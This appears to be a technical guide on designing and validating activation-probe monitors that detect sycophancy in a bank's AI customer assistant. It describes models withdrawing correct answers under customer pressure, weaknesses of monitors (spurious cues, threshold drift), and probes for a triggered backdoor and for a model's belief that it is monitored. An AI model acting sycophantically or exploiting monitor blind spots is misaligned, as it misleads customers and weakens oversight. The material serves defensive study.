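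LLM judges are much cheaper than human labellers, and many monitors depend on them indirectly. Anthropic's persona-vector method, for example, uses one to sort replies. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, GPT-4o matched the majority of the human labellers 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. Pulipaka and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Their judge scored 0.75 on the conversations used for validation and 0.63 on a held-out set, compared with 0.60 between humans.

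These results do not mean that judges are better than people, because a majority vote smooths out individual mistakes and so is easier to match than one person's opinion. Judges also do best on the replies that people agree about. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.70 between its judge and the majority of four annotators, rising to 0.93 on the replies that all four labelled the same way. Human and judge labels are both least reliable on borderline replies, which matter most when a bank sets a threshold.

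To test for sycophancy with paired prompts, a researcher asks the model the same question twice, changing only the view the user expresses, and checks whether the answer changes to match that view. Nobody has to judge whether a response is flattering, and the method can work even when the question has no correct answer. The later version of *ELEPHANT* presents a moral conflict from each side in turn and finds that models often tell both parties they are right.

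The method fails if anything else differs between the prompts, as Gupta and colleagues found when they audited SycEval. That benchmark compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards, but in its milder versions only the earlier objection names a specific alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues wrote a later objection that also named one and tested it on small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both objections named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. A bank writing its own pairs should therefore change only the customer's opinion and keep the length, tone and amount of detail the same.

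### Labels from rerunning the model

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, extend controlled comparison to single sentences. They studied four small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each conversation ended with a multiple-choice science question and a wrong suggestion from the user, often after the user had shared a personal worry. To rule out ignorance as the cause of wrong answers, they had each model answer every question ten times without pressure and kept only the questions it usually got right.

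They then looked for the sentences in the working that committed the model to the user's answer. They cut the text just before a sentence, let the model finish 20 times and recorded how often it reached the correct answer. They did the same after cutting just behind the sentence:

importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it

A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, a user whose grandmother came from a village destroyed by a tsunami suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation were the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model had been leaning towards the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but switched after writing a sentence that mentioned the village.

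The full analysis covered 509 conversations and more than 200,000 reruns. In the Llama-based model, it found 1,462 sycophantic anchors. About 87% of the sycophantic conversations contained at least one strong anchor, compared with 13% of those where the model resisted. These figures imply roughly ten anchors in each affected conversation, out of about 20 sentences. A share can fall by 50 percentage points only twice before it has to recover, so the models must have wavered repeatedly, and often committed at several sentences rather than one.

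Duszenko and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the end of each sentence to distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. The probes reached 74% to 85% balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally, so guessing scores 50%. Similar probes at the end of the user's question, before the model had written anything, scored only 55% to 68%. In these conversations, most of the detectable sycophancy developed while the model was writing.

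To see whether activations added anything, the researchers compared the probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier whose only input was which words each sentence contained. For this test they counted any sentence that changed the share of correct answers by at least 20 percentage points.

| Model | Probe | Words only | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
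| Qwen-based, 7 billion | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Qwen-based, 1.5 billion | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

The probe clearly beat word counts on Llama, by 15 points, but clearly lost to them on Falcon. With the stricter 50-point threshold, it also beat them on both Qwen models, by 5.1 and 3.1 points. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that Falcon, which has a different architecture, may store the relevant information somewhere they didn't probe. Falcon's sycophancy may also be easy to detect from its wording. Either way, a bank can't assume that a result for one model applies to its own. Word counting is also a fairly weak baseline, and an LLM judge reading the same sentences might have narrowed the probe's lead on Llama.

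The method is valuable for labelling because it measures how a sentence affects the answer instead of how it sounds. But it needs a question with a known answer, so it can't label praise or poor decisions, and the study used only multiple-choice questions. The labels also depended on an LLM judge to mark the answers, and the Llama-based model marked its own. Each conversation took about 400 reruns, so a bank could label a few hundred replies about mortgage charges, but labelling 100,000 replies a month would take 40 million reruns.

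### Small error rates and a rare trait

Most banks would probably use an LLM judge for most of the labelling. Suppose the example bank's judge correctly labels 90% of sycophantic replies (its sensitivity) and 98% of acceptable ones (its specificity), which makes it better than the judges described above. On an even mix of the two, it would have a kappa of 0.88.

In one month's traffic, the results are:

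- 1,000 sycophantic replies × 90% = 900 correctly labelled sycophantic
- 99,000 acceptable replies × 2% = 1,980 wrongly labelled sycophantic
- 900 + 1,980 = 2,880 replies labelled sycophantic, or 2.88% of the total

Only 900 of the 2,880 flagged replies, about 31%, are sycophantic. On the even mix, it would be about 98%. The judge's error rates are no higher in real traffic, but acceptable replies there outnumber sycophantic ones 99 to 1, so a larger share of its flags are false positives.

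A perfect monitor would score poorly against these labels. It would flag exactly the 1,000 sycophantic replies, which include only 900 of the 2,880 that the judge labelled sycophantic, so it would appear to catch just 31%. A monitor that copied all the judge's mistakes would get a perfect score. Developers who trained and tested a probe with the same judge could therefore report excellent results for a probe that mostly flags acceptable replies.

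If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can work back to the true share of sycophantic replies:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01, the correct 1%. But the answer depends heavily on the specificity, which the bank has to estimate. If staff check 500 acceptable replies and find that the judge mislabelled 10, the true error rate could plausibly be between 1% and 3.6%, so the share of sycophantic replies could be anywhere from about 2% to practically zero.

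Having people reread the 2,880 replies that the judge labelled sycophantic helps more. This would take 48 hours at a minute per reply, and careful readers would remove most of the false labels. They would not find the 100 sycophantic replies that the judge missed, which are spread among the other 97,120 replies. Someone reading 1,000 of those at random would expect to find about one.

### What the bank should write down

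The definition should start with one form of sycophancy. For this bank, the natural choice is giving up a correct answer under pressure, because staff can check answers against product terms and this failure can directly cost customers money. If the bank also wants to detect agreement with false premises or poor decisions, it should define and label each form separately and report the monitor's results for each.

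The bank also has to choose whether the monitor scores tokens, replies or whole conversations. A probe can score every token, but raters can't judge whether a single word such as "no" is sycophantic. Whole conversations are easier to judge, and in the FIGS tests 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply. But a score for the whole conversation comes too late to hold back a bad answer. Scoring each reply is the best compromise, provided that raters read the reply together with everything that came before it.

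The definition also needs a rule for severity. Pulipaka and colleagues use a four-point scale based on the effect of deleting the most sycophantic sentence. A failure is mild if the recommendation stays the same and serious if the message changes. About a third of the failures they found under the standard prompt fell in the two serious grades. If the same were true at the bank, restricting the definition to serious cases would leave about 333 cases a month instead of 1,000. With the same error rates, only 13% of the judge's labels would be right. The bank may still prefer the narrower definition, but it will need more human labelling to support it.

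Finally, the bank should say how well raters must agree before it uses their labels. None of the supervisors gives a figure. Since people in these studies reached kappas of about 0.6, and the bank's raters would have the mortgage terms in front of them, 0.7 seems a reasonable minimum. The full statement might read:

The monitor flags a reply if the assistant withdraws or contradicts a correct statement about a product or account after the customer disagrees without new evidence, and acting on the reply could cost the customer money. Two trained raters read the conversation up to and including each reply and label it independently, and a third settles disagreements. The bank uses the labels only if the first two raters reach a kappa of at least 0.7 on a trial set in which about half the replies are suspected cases.

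If the raters fall short, the bank should look at the replies they disagreed about before replacing any of them. Raters often disagree because the statement doesn't settle a question, such as whether "my neighbour didn't pay a charge" counts as new evidence.

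## Building the monitor and documenting its design

Once the bank has a definition and some labelled replies, its developers must choose the monitor's training examples, the layer, the tokens to read, a way of combining those tokens, a classifier and a threshold. Developers could disagree about almost all of these, and published results often support different choices for different traits. A validator therefore needs to know what the developers chose, what else they tried and which data they used to decide. Their documentation is good enough if an engineer who has never met them could rebuild the monitor from it and get the same scores.

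### Contrasting examples

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, so the groups should differ in sycophancy and as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used matched pairs. In one pair, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks the model which country it believes the city is in. Both examples use this same message, but the reply is Germany in one and Kyrgyzstan in the other. They trained on 1,368 examples of each kind.

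In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agreed with a user who was right. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would wrongly flag these as sycophantic. The bank needs similar examples, such as a customer who correctly points out that their mortgage has no early-repayment charge.

Small additions to the wording can matter too. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three ways of computing a sycophancy direction. The one that changed the model's behaviour most came from replies with an added phrase such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake." If apologies appear only in a monitor's sycophantic examples, its probe may flag apologies even when the assistant has made a real mistake and should apologise.

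The bank will have to write most of its examples. If 1% of replies are sycophantic, finding 500 real ones means reading about 50,000 replies, which takes more than 800 hours. But a few real examples may help a lot. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on synthetic text to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used, half of them high-stakes, clearly improved the probes. The bank would need about 27 hours of reading to find 16 real sycophantic replies.

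Developers should also record which form of sycophancy the examples show. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and that probes trained on one cluster worked well within it but poorly on the other. Adding more examples from the same cluster is unlikely to improve a probe's performance on the other.

### Choosing a layer

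Developers normally train a probe at each candidate layer and keep the best probe. To compare layers without using the test data, they can use cross-validation: they divide the training examples into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every part.

The layer chosen for a monitor depends on which layers its developers try. In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose layers 21 to 23 for a sycophancy monitor on a Llama-based reasoning model with 32 layers. Duszenko and colleagues chose layer 28 for the same model, but they had searched only the last quarter of the layers, which excluded layers 21 to 23. The two teams also used different training examples, so either choice may have been right for its purpose. A reader could not learn any of this from a record that contained only "layer 28, chosen by cross-validation".

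McKenzie and colleagues document their choice of layer well. They used layer 31 of an 80-layer model because it looked best in an early experiment, and they disclose that layer 30 did better in a later run. Accuracy declined slowly after layer 30, so using layer 31 probably reduced it only slightly.

The record should also give the numerical precision of the monitored model. Hu and colleagues ran the Llama-based model with 4-bit weights, and Bajwa and Poesio ran theirs with 8-bit weights. This compression saves memory but slightly alters the activations. If the bank trains a probe on a compressed copy but monitors the full model, it should retest the probe on the full model.

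### Turning activations into a score

The simplest direction to compute is the difference of means:

θ = average of sycophantic examples − average of acceptable examples

The score of a new reply is its projection onto this direction, a weighted sum of its activations x with the entries of θ as the weights:

score = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and constant b that best predict the labels, and it converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

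p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the methods can give different results. Suppose the first entry tracks sycophancy, the second mostly tracks reply length, and the developers have six labelled replies.

| Reply | Label | Activations | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sycophantic | (4, 2) | 18 | 0.73 |
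| B | Sycophantic | (5, 6) | 33 | 0.95 |
| C | Sycophantic | (6, 7) | 39 | 0.99 |
| D | Acceptable | (1, 1) | 6 | 0.01 |
| E | Acceptable | (2, 0) | 6 | 0.05 |
| F | Acceptable | (3, 5) | 24 | 0.27 |

The sycophantic replies average (5, 5) and the acceptable ones (2, 2), so θ is (3, 3). Because the sycophantic replies in this sample happen to be longer, θ gives length as much weight as sycophancy. With a threshold of 21, halfway between the two groups' average scores, the monitor misses A, which is sycophantic but short, and flags F, which is acceptable but long. The logistic scores use a weight of 2 for sycophancy, a weight of 0 for length and a constant of −7 (a real fit would produce less round numbers). Because length doesn't affect these scores, a threshold of 0.5 classifies all six replies correctly.

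With thousands of activations and a few hundred examples, logistic regression can find weights that fit the training replies by chance. Developers reduce this risk by penalising large weights, and must record the strength of the penalty. Difference of means is easier to reproduce because it has no such setting.

Earlier research suggested that logistic regression was better for detecting a trait and that difference of means was better for steering, which adds the direction to the activations to change behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio found this pattern for deception and high-stakes conversations but the reverse for sycophancy, apparently partly because of the data. They tested only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The bank's developers should try both methods and keep both results.

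### Choosing and combining tokens

The developers also have to decide which tokens' activations to use. For this bank they should take only tokens from the assistant's reply, because if they included the customer's message, the probe could learn to recognise insistent customers. They also need to decide how to handle formatting markers, such as the one that ends a turn. Bajwa and Poesio excluded these from their high-stakes data, where they made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both groups.

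Developers can get one score from many tokens by using the last token, the average over all tokens or the highest-scoring token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares these methods for truthfulness and for sentiment in reviews. Taking the highest-scoring token was worse than using the last one in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. Averaging also did worse than the last token on truthfulness but not on sentiment, perhaps because sentiment is spread over a whole review. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, the last token did consistently badly and averaging did well. The best method seems to depend on where in the text the trait appears, so the bank can only find out which one works best by testing them on its own replies.

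Attention pooling learns which tokens to emphasise. It uses two directions: q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines the token's score. For token activations x₁, x₂ and so on:

weight of token j = e^(q · xⱼ) / sum of e^(q · xₖ) over all tokens k

score = sum over all tokens of weight × (v · xⱼ)

Suppose a reply has 100 tokens. The five that withdraw a correct warning each score 8, and the rest score 0. A plain average gives 0.4, which is easy to miss. If attention gives each of the five tokens 20 times the weight of each of the rest, the score rises to 4.1. If the same five tokens appeared in a reply of 1,000 tokens, the average would fall to 0.04 and the attention score to about 0.7. The attention score therefore also falls as replies get longer, but more slowly than the average.

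In practice, the gain from using attention instead of averaging may be small. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention performed best overall, but only slightly better than averaging. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier.

With attention pooling, a probe can also fail by giving little weight to a word it scored correctly. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but most of the weight went to harmless words such as "research", so the probe classified the request as low-stakes. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many alarms on long inputs. They got better results by replacing the weighted average with the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. A validator should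 therefore ask for an attention probe's results by input length, and for the weights on some of the replies the probe misclassified.

Training an attention probe also starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can produce different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained many probes and kept those that did best on validation data. This is legitimate, but developers who do it should record how many probes they trained.

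### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona-vector method automates most of the work of building a direction. A developer supplies a trait's name and a plain-language description. The software then generates some prompts that draw out the trait and others that draw out its opposite, collects the model's replies, and computes the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. Anthropic applied the method to Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

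Anthropic's researchers checked the vectors by adding them to the models' activations while the models wrote. Adding the sycophancy vector made a model flatter the user, which suggests that the vector is related to flattery. But Anthropic describes sycophancy as insincere flattery, while the bank wants to detect withdrawn warnings. The automated method's suitability depends on the description it starts from, so the developers should keep that description and the prompts the method generated from it.

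The most relevant experiment for a monitor used system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Anthropic's researchers wrote prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and combined them with different user questions. In this experiment, the projection, read before the model replied, gave an indication of what the reply would be like.

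That is encouraging, but a test like this can produce a high correlation even if the score is useless for comparing replies written under the same system prompt. Suppose a researcher tests four questions under each of two prompts:

| System prompt | Projections | Sycophancy ratings of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages flattery | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 10, 20, 10, 20 |
| Encourages flattery | 8, 8, 10, 10 | 80, 90, 80, 90 |

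Across all eight replies, the correlation between projection and rating is 0.96, but within each row it is exactly zero, so the score only reflects which prompt the researcher used.

The bank's assistant will probably have the same system prompt in every conversation, so a correlation that comes from differences between prompts is of little use. The validator should ask for the correlation, or preferably the AUROC, among replies written under the bank's prompt.

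*Gotta Catch them all (2026)* trained probes for three modes of sycophancy on conversations with system prompts that gave the model a persona. Removing those prompts shifted the activations by a large constant amount, but new probes trained without them still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Activations can therefore contain information about sycophancy even without persona prompts. However, a threshold set with those prompts may still be badly wrong without them, because a constant shift in the activations moves every score.

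Persona vectors can also pick up things that human raters would not label as sycophancy. When Anthropic's researchers used them to search a large set of real conversations for risky training data, some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector. These matches were useful in the search, because training on the highest-scoring samples made models more sycophantic, but in a monitor similar matches could be false alarms.

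### MONICA's running score

Hu and colleagues designed MONICA to detect sycophancy while a reasoning model is still working towards its answer. They first compared whole responses, but sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones were hard to distinguish because the responses were mostly long stretches of ordinary reasoning, with only a few telling sentences. The difference was clearer in shorter passages.

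The training set began with 500 common-sense questions. Each was given four kinds of misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and Qwen3-4B answered the resulting 2,000 questions. GPT-4o divided the responses into early, middle and late stages and picked out typical sycophantic and non-sycophantic passages, which people checked and cleaned. This gave 2,000 examples of each kind for training a logistic probe at every layer.

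The probe's output, which Hu and colleagues call the sycophantic drift score, is the logistic formula above. MONICA computes it after every third sentence-ending mark, using the average activations of the last five tokens at three neighbouring layers. If the highest of the three scores exceeds 0.5, MONICA steers the model away from sycophancy for the rest of the response, using this strength:

strength = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × average score

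For example, if the scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the highest is above 0.5 and the average is 0.6, so the strength is 60% of the way from the minimum to the maximum.

Most of the published results are for the monitor and the steering combined. Hu and colleagues tested three small reasoning models on 12 datasets against four other methods, and MONICA came first or second on 33 of 48 measures. On moral questions where a user suggested a wrong answer, it raised the Llama-based model's share of correct answers from 38.1% to 43.6%. But with MONICA, the three models still chose the user's wrong answer 34.2% of the time on average, compared with 33.8% when they were simply told to criticise and revise their own drafts.

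There is less evidence on how well the probe detects sycophancy. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy was above 80% in the middle and later layers, but the test examples came from the same procedure as the training data. The bank could still use a running score, which might let it stop a bad reply before the customer sees it. It should be more cautious about letting an alarm trigger steering automatically. Steering changes the assistant's activations and therefore its replies, which the validator would then have to check for accuracy.

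### Sparse autoencoders and work at Barclays

One objection to all these probes is that nobody can say what the individual weights mean. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by breaking the activations down into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. It is a small neural network trained to rebuild the activations h from the features z:

z = ReLU(W · h + b)

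ĥ = D · z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the entries of z). A larger α gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often with help from another language model. A monitor can feed z into a logistic probe instead of the raw activations.

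The closest thing to a test of this in banking is *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), by Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, who work in Quantitative Analytics at Barclays. They studied AI agents that can call outside tools, such as a market-data service. They trained one probe to predict whether an agent's next step needed a tool and another to predict how risky the tool call would be. A bank might want to know, for instance, that an agent is about to send a client instruction. The tests used two open models and a public dataset of tool-using conversations.

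The more explainable version was less accurate. This table shows how often each kind of probe correctly predicted whether a step needed a tool.

| Model | Raw activations | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% |

On GPT-OSS, the feature-based probe missed 26% of the steps that needed a tool, while the raw probe missed 18%. Tatsat and Shater accept the higher miss rate because auditors can examine named features. When they tested the probes on a second dataset without retraining, the feature-based probe did better than the raw probe on GPT-OSS and worse on Gemma.

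The feature names are of limited help. The leading features for predicting tool use included "legal and formal language" for GPT-OSS and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" for Gemma. An auditor who learned that an alarm depended on punctuation would have a reason to distrust the monitor but little explanation for the alarm. Features about passwords and accounts, which were prominent in the Gemma risk probe, make more sense.

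To check whether the features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set the most important ones to zero and ran the probe again. Removing ten features changed 4 of 10 decisions on GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only 1 of 10 on Gemma. Ten decisions per model is a very small sample. The test also shows only what the probe depends on. Tatsat and Shater state that it doesn't establish what causes the agent to call a tool.

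Their paper also shows why a validator should ask for raw counts. For the risk probe on GPT-OSS, the main results give a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights the three risk levels equally) of 0.64, but an appendix gives 0.699 for what it describes as the same result. Recalculating from the published counts of correct and incorrect predictions gives 0.699. The main results and the appendix also disagree for Gemma, and the appendix is again correct.

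In an earlier paper with the same main title, Tatsat and Shater (2025) looked at language models in finance more broadly. One experiment used sparse-autoencoder features to flag biased wording in loan applications, scoring each sentence by the share of its active features that were related to bias. Three biased sentences scored between 0.36 and 0.41, and two neutral ones scored 0.25 and 0.28. Five invented sentences can demonstrate the idea but are far too few to set a threshold. In another experiment, the model looked up financial documents whenever finance-related features made up less than 20% of the total activation, a threshold they say they chose for illustration.

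The 2025 paper states that its views are not necessarily those of Barclays, and that financial firms had not widely adopted such methods. Neither paper deals with sycophancy. They show that quantitative staff at a large bank take the approach seriously, but they don't show that a bank relies on it.

With a feature-based monitor, the example bank's validator would have to review the autoencoder's training data, reconstruction error and labels as well as the probe. Tatsat and Shater also warn that features may change with the model version or how developers train the autoencoder. A sensible compromise would be to use the raw probe for alarms and the features to investigate some of its mistakes.

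### The threshold and separate data

Developers who try 32 layers, four ways of combining tokens and two classifiers have 256 candidate monitors. Suppose each has a true accuracy of 80% and the developers compare them on 200 replies. Most will score within about three points of 80%, but the best could easily reach 85% by luck. Reporting that 85% as the monitor's accuracy would overstate it by five points.

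They therefore need four separate sets of data: one to train the candidates, one to choose between them, one to set the threshold and one for the final test. Each conversation should stay in a single set, as should each matched pair, because two replies to the same customer about the same mortgage will have much in common.

Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on a different kind of data from the data they used to set thresholds. For example, they trained without any long inputs and then tested on long ones. This gives a better idea of how a monitor will perform on traffic its developers didn't anticipate.

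Setting the threshold requires ordinary traffic, because written examples contain far too many sycophantic replies and their acceptable replies may be unusually easy to classify. The sample must also be large, because with 200 acceptable replies, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on only two. MONICA's threshold of 0.5 is a natural default for a logistic score, but it has no special meaning on data with a different mix of replies.

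### The bank's design record

The record below is for the example bank, and all its entries are invented. The developers chose averaging instead of attention because the difference in accuracy was too small to justify the extra validation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Hold replies that withdraw or contradict a correct product statement after the customer disagrees without new evidence, if acting on them could cost the customer money |
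| Outside its scope | Praise, false premises, poor decisions, languages other than English |
| Monitored model | Supplier's version 4.2, 48 layers, 16-bit weights, system prompt dated 3 August |
| Labels | Two raters and a third for disagreements; kappa 0.74 on the trial set |
| Training examples | 600 sycophantic and 600 acceptable replies; in 200 of the acceptable ones the assistant rightly accepts a correction; 50 of the 1,200 come from real traffic |
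| Layer | 30, the best of 24 tried (every second layer) |
| Tokens | The assistant's latest reply, without formatting markers |
| Pooling | Average activation; attention scored 0.01 AUROC higher |
| Classifier | Logistic regression on standardised activations; weights, constant and penalty stored with the code |
| Candidates compared | 144 (24 layers, 3 pooling methods, 2 classifiers), on 400 replies from other conversations |
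| Threshold | 0.87, set on 3,000 random replies from October; flags 30 of the 2,969 that raters found acceptable |
| Test data | Chosen and held by the validator; the developers have not seen it |
| Known weaknesses | No tests on conversations above 8,000 tokens; apologies tend to raise the score |
| Changes that require a new test | Model version, numerical precision, system prompt, product range or definition |
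| Owner | Head of customer assistant development |

The validator can check the record by asking an engineer outside the team to rebuild the monitor from it and the training data. The rebuilt monitor and the original should give nearly identical scores on a sample of, say, 50 replies. If they don't, the developers have probably left a detail out of the record, such as how they standardised the activations or which formatting markers they removed.

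## Conceptual soundness: does the monitor detect the trait itself?

The design record shows how the developers built the monitor, but the validator also needs a reason to believe that it responds to sycophancy and not to something that tends to occur with it. For a credit model, much of this kind of support comes from theory. Borrowers with large debts relative to their income have less to fall back on, so it makes sense for the model to give weight to debt. No comparable theory explains why a particular activation at layer 30 should rise when an assistant gives in to a customer.

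In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies allow for models like this. They write that evaluating the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. They don't define an interpretability measure. A probe helps people interpret the language model, but here the probe is itself the model under validation, and its weights don't reveal what it detects. Being an interpretability tool is therefore not enough for the monitor to satisfy the guidance, though the bank's developers might argue that it is.

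### Decodability and use

If a probe classifies new examples accurately, the trait is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. Barez and colleagues explain that the probe may still be detecting something that accompanies the trait in the examples, such as an apology. They add that the language model may never use the information the probe relies on, because later layers can ignore what earlier ones computed.

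For a bank that only wants to detect sycophancy, the concern that the monitor might be detecting apologies instead is much more serious than the concern that the activations it uses might not influence the reply. Credit models use many facts that predict default without causing it, such as the number of recent applications for credit, and a monitor could likewise work well using activations that have no influence on the reply. But a monitor that detects apologies instead of sycophancy will miss replies that give in without apologising, and it may stop working when a supplier changes the assistant's style.

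Barez and colleagues accept that a probe can be useful for detection without any evidence about causes. In their example, a language model behaved normally until a trigger appeared in its prompt. Researchers built a detector from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. However, Barez and colleagues consider probes appropriate for early detection, not for judging whether a model is safe. A bank that stops reading replies because its monitor raises few alarms comes close to using the monitor to judge safety.

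Their survey also sets out six standards for probing research. Researchers should compare a probe with one trained on random labels, keep it as simple as possible, and test whether the language model uses the information. They should report results for all layers, not just the best one, distinguish the presence of information from its use, and repeat the work with different random seeds and data splits. The bank's validator can use most of these directly, but needs further tests to find out whether the monitor detects sycophancy or something that resembles it.

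### Shuffled labels and random directions

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels. The bank's developers had 1,200 training examples. If the supplier's model has 5,000 activations per token, their probe could probably separate the two groups perfectly even with random labels. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the probe detects the trait.

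To check for this, the validator shuffles the labels, trains a new probe on them and measures its accuracy on replies outside the training set. Barez and colleagues describe the resulting comparison as selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with random labels

If the real probe classifies 91% of new replies correctly and the shuffled probe 50%, selectivity is 41 percentage points. If the shuffled probe scored 65%, the validator should suspect a mistake, such as the same replies appearing in both the training and test sets. Simple probes are easier to defend on this point. *Linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, a forum post, argues that a good result from a more complex probe is weaker evidence about the language model and stronger evidence about the probe.

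Validators can use random directions to measure how much of a result comes from trying many candidates. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied systems that check text against written rules in fields such as data protection and financial regulation. Their detector uses a difference of means, calculated from as few as ten pairs of compliant and non-compliant texts, and reached an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 regulatory domains. When they put 200 random directions through the same selection process, the average was 0.714. A validator who compared the detector with 0.5 instead of 0.714 would have overestimated how much the difference of means contributed. The bank's developers compared 144 candidates, so the validator should put random directions through the same 144-way search.

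Passing these tests makes luck an unlikely explanation. But a probe that detected only apologies would pass them easily, because apologies are a real pattern in the data.

### Text-only baselines

By the end of a reply, the activations reflect the words the model has written, so an activation monitor may do little more than count words. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, a probe beat word counts by 15 points on one model and lost by 9 on another, so the validator has to compare the monitor with word counts on the bank's own model.

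Many published tests can't show whether a monitor detects the trait itself. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven public compliance benchmarks using a classifier that only counted words and had no information about the policies. It scored between about 0.90 and 0.98 on four of them, including one labeled by human experts. A detector can therefore score very well on such a benchmark without using the policy at all.

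Even a direction unrelated to compliance, which tracked positive and negative sentiment in film reviews, averaged 0.914 across the 20 domains and was the strongest simple baseline in 14 of them. Descriptions of violations presumably tend to sound negative. Replies that give in to a customer probably tend to sound warm, so the bank should include a sentiment baseline too.

Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their detector should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains. It did so in 11. An earlier calculation gave 13, partly because it accidentally left out the sentiment baseline. The bank's validator should therefore choose the baselines before seeing the results and check that the final comparison includes all of them.

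On average, the detector lost its advantage over word counts when it was tested on new data. Sadhu and colleagues pooled 11 datasets covering compliance and safety, and tested the detector on each one after building it from the other ten. The detector and word counts both averaged 0.728, but their scores differed widely on individual datasets. On the main compliance dataset the detector scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the detector scored only 0.549 and word counts 0.865. The validator should ask for separate results on mortgages, cards and savings, because the monitor could be close to guessing on one product without the average showing it.

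Thresholds transferred even less well than directions. When Sadhu and colleagues applied one threshold across domains, the false positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. The detector could still rank cases within many of the domains, but the same score meant different things in different domains. If the bank sets its threshold of 0.87 mostly on mortgage conversations, that threshold may be unreliable for conversations about pensions.

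A probe that ties with a text-only baseline may still use more than words, since two classifiers can have the same score and make different mistakes. If a word-based classifier or an LLM judge catches just as many sycophantic replies, the bank could use it instead and stop depending on the supplier for access to activations. If the probe clearly beats the baseline, the activations add information, but that information could reflect the customer's insistence rather than the assistant's sycophancy.

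### Removing telltale text

Validators can also test what a monitor depends on by removing suspicious words and scoring the text again, but this test is less conclusive when the remaining text contains the same information. The cases in Sadhu and colleagues' main dataset included a statement of the outcome, such as a fine of €725,000 for privacy violations. Removing these statements and refitting the detector lowered its AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the description usually revealed the answer.

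*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control experiment that removes the lying itself. It used probes that distinguish conversations in which a model was told to be honest from ones in which it was told to deceive. When the probes scored inserted responses that made no claim, and so could not be lies, the probes still told the two kinds of conversation apart. A high AUROC on that task therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lying, because it may be detecting the instruction to lie.

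*Probing is not enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes what seems to be a similar mistake, in which a probe for whether a model believes someone is monitoring it turned out to track the text of the prompt. The bank's monitor is at risk too, because 1,150 of its 1,200 training examples are artificial. If the developers obtained the sycophantic examples by instructing the assistant to please the customer, the monitor may have learned to recognise the instruction.

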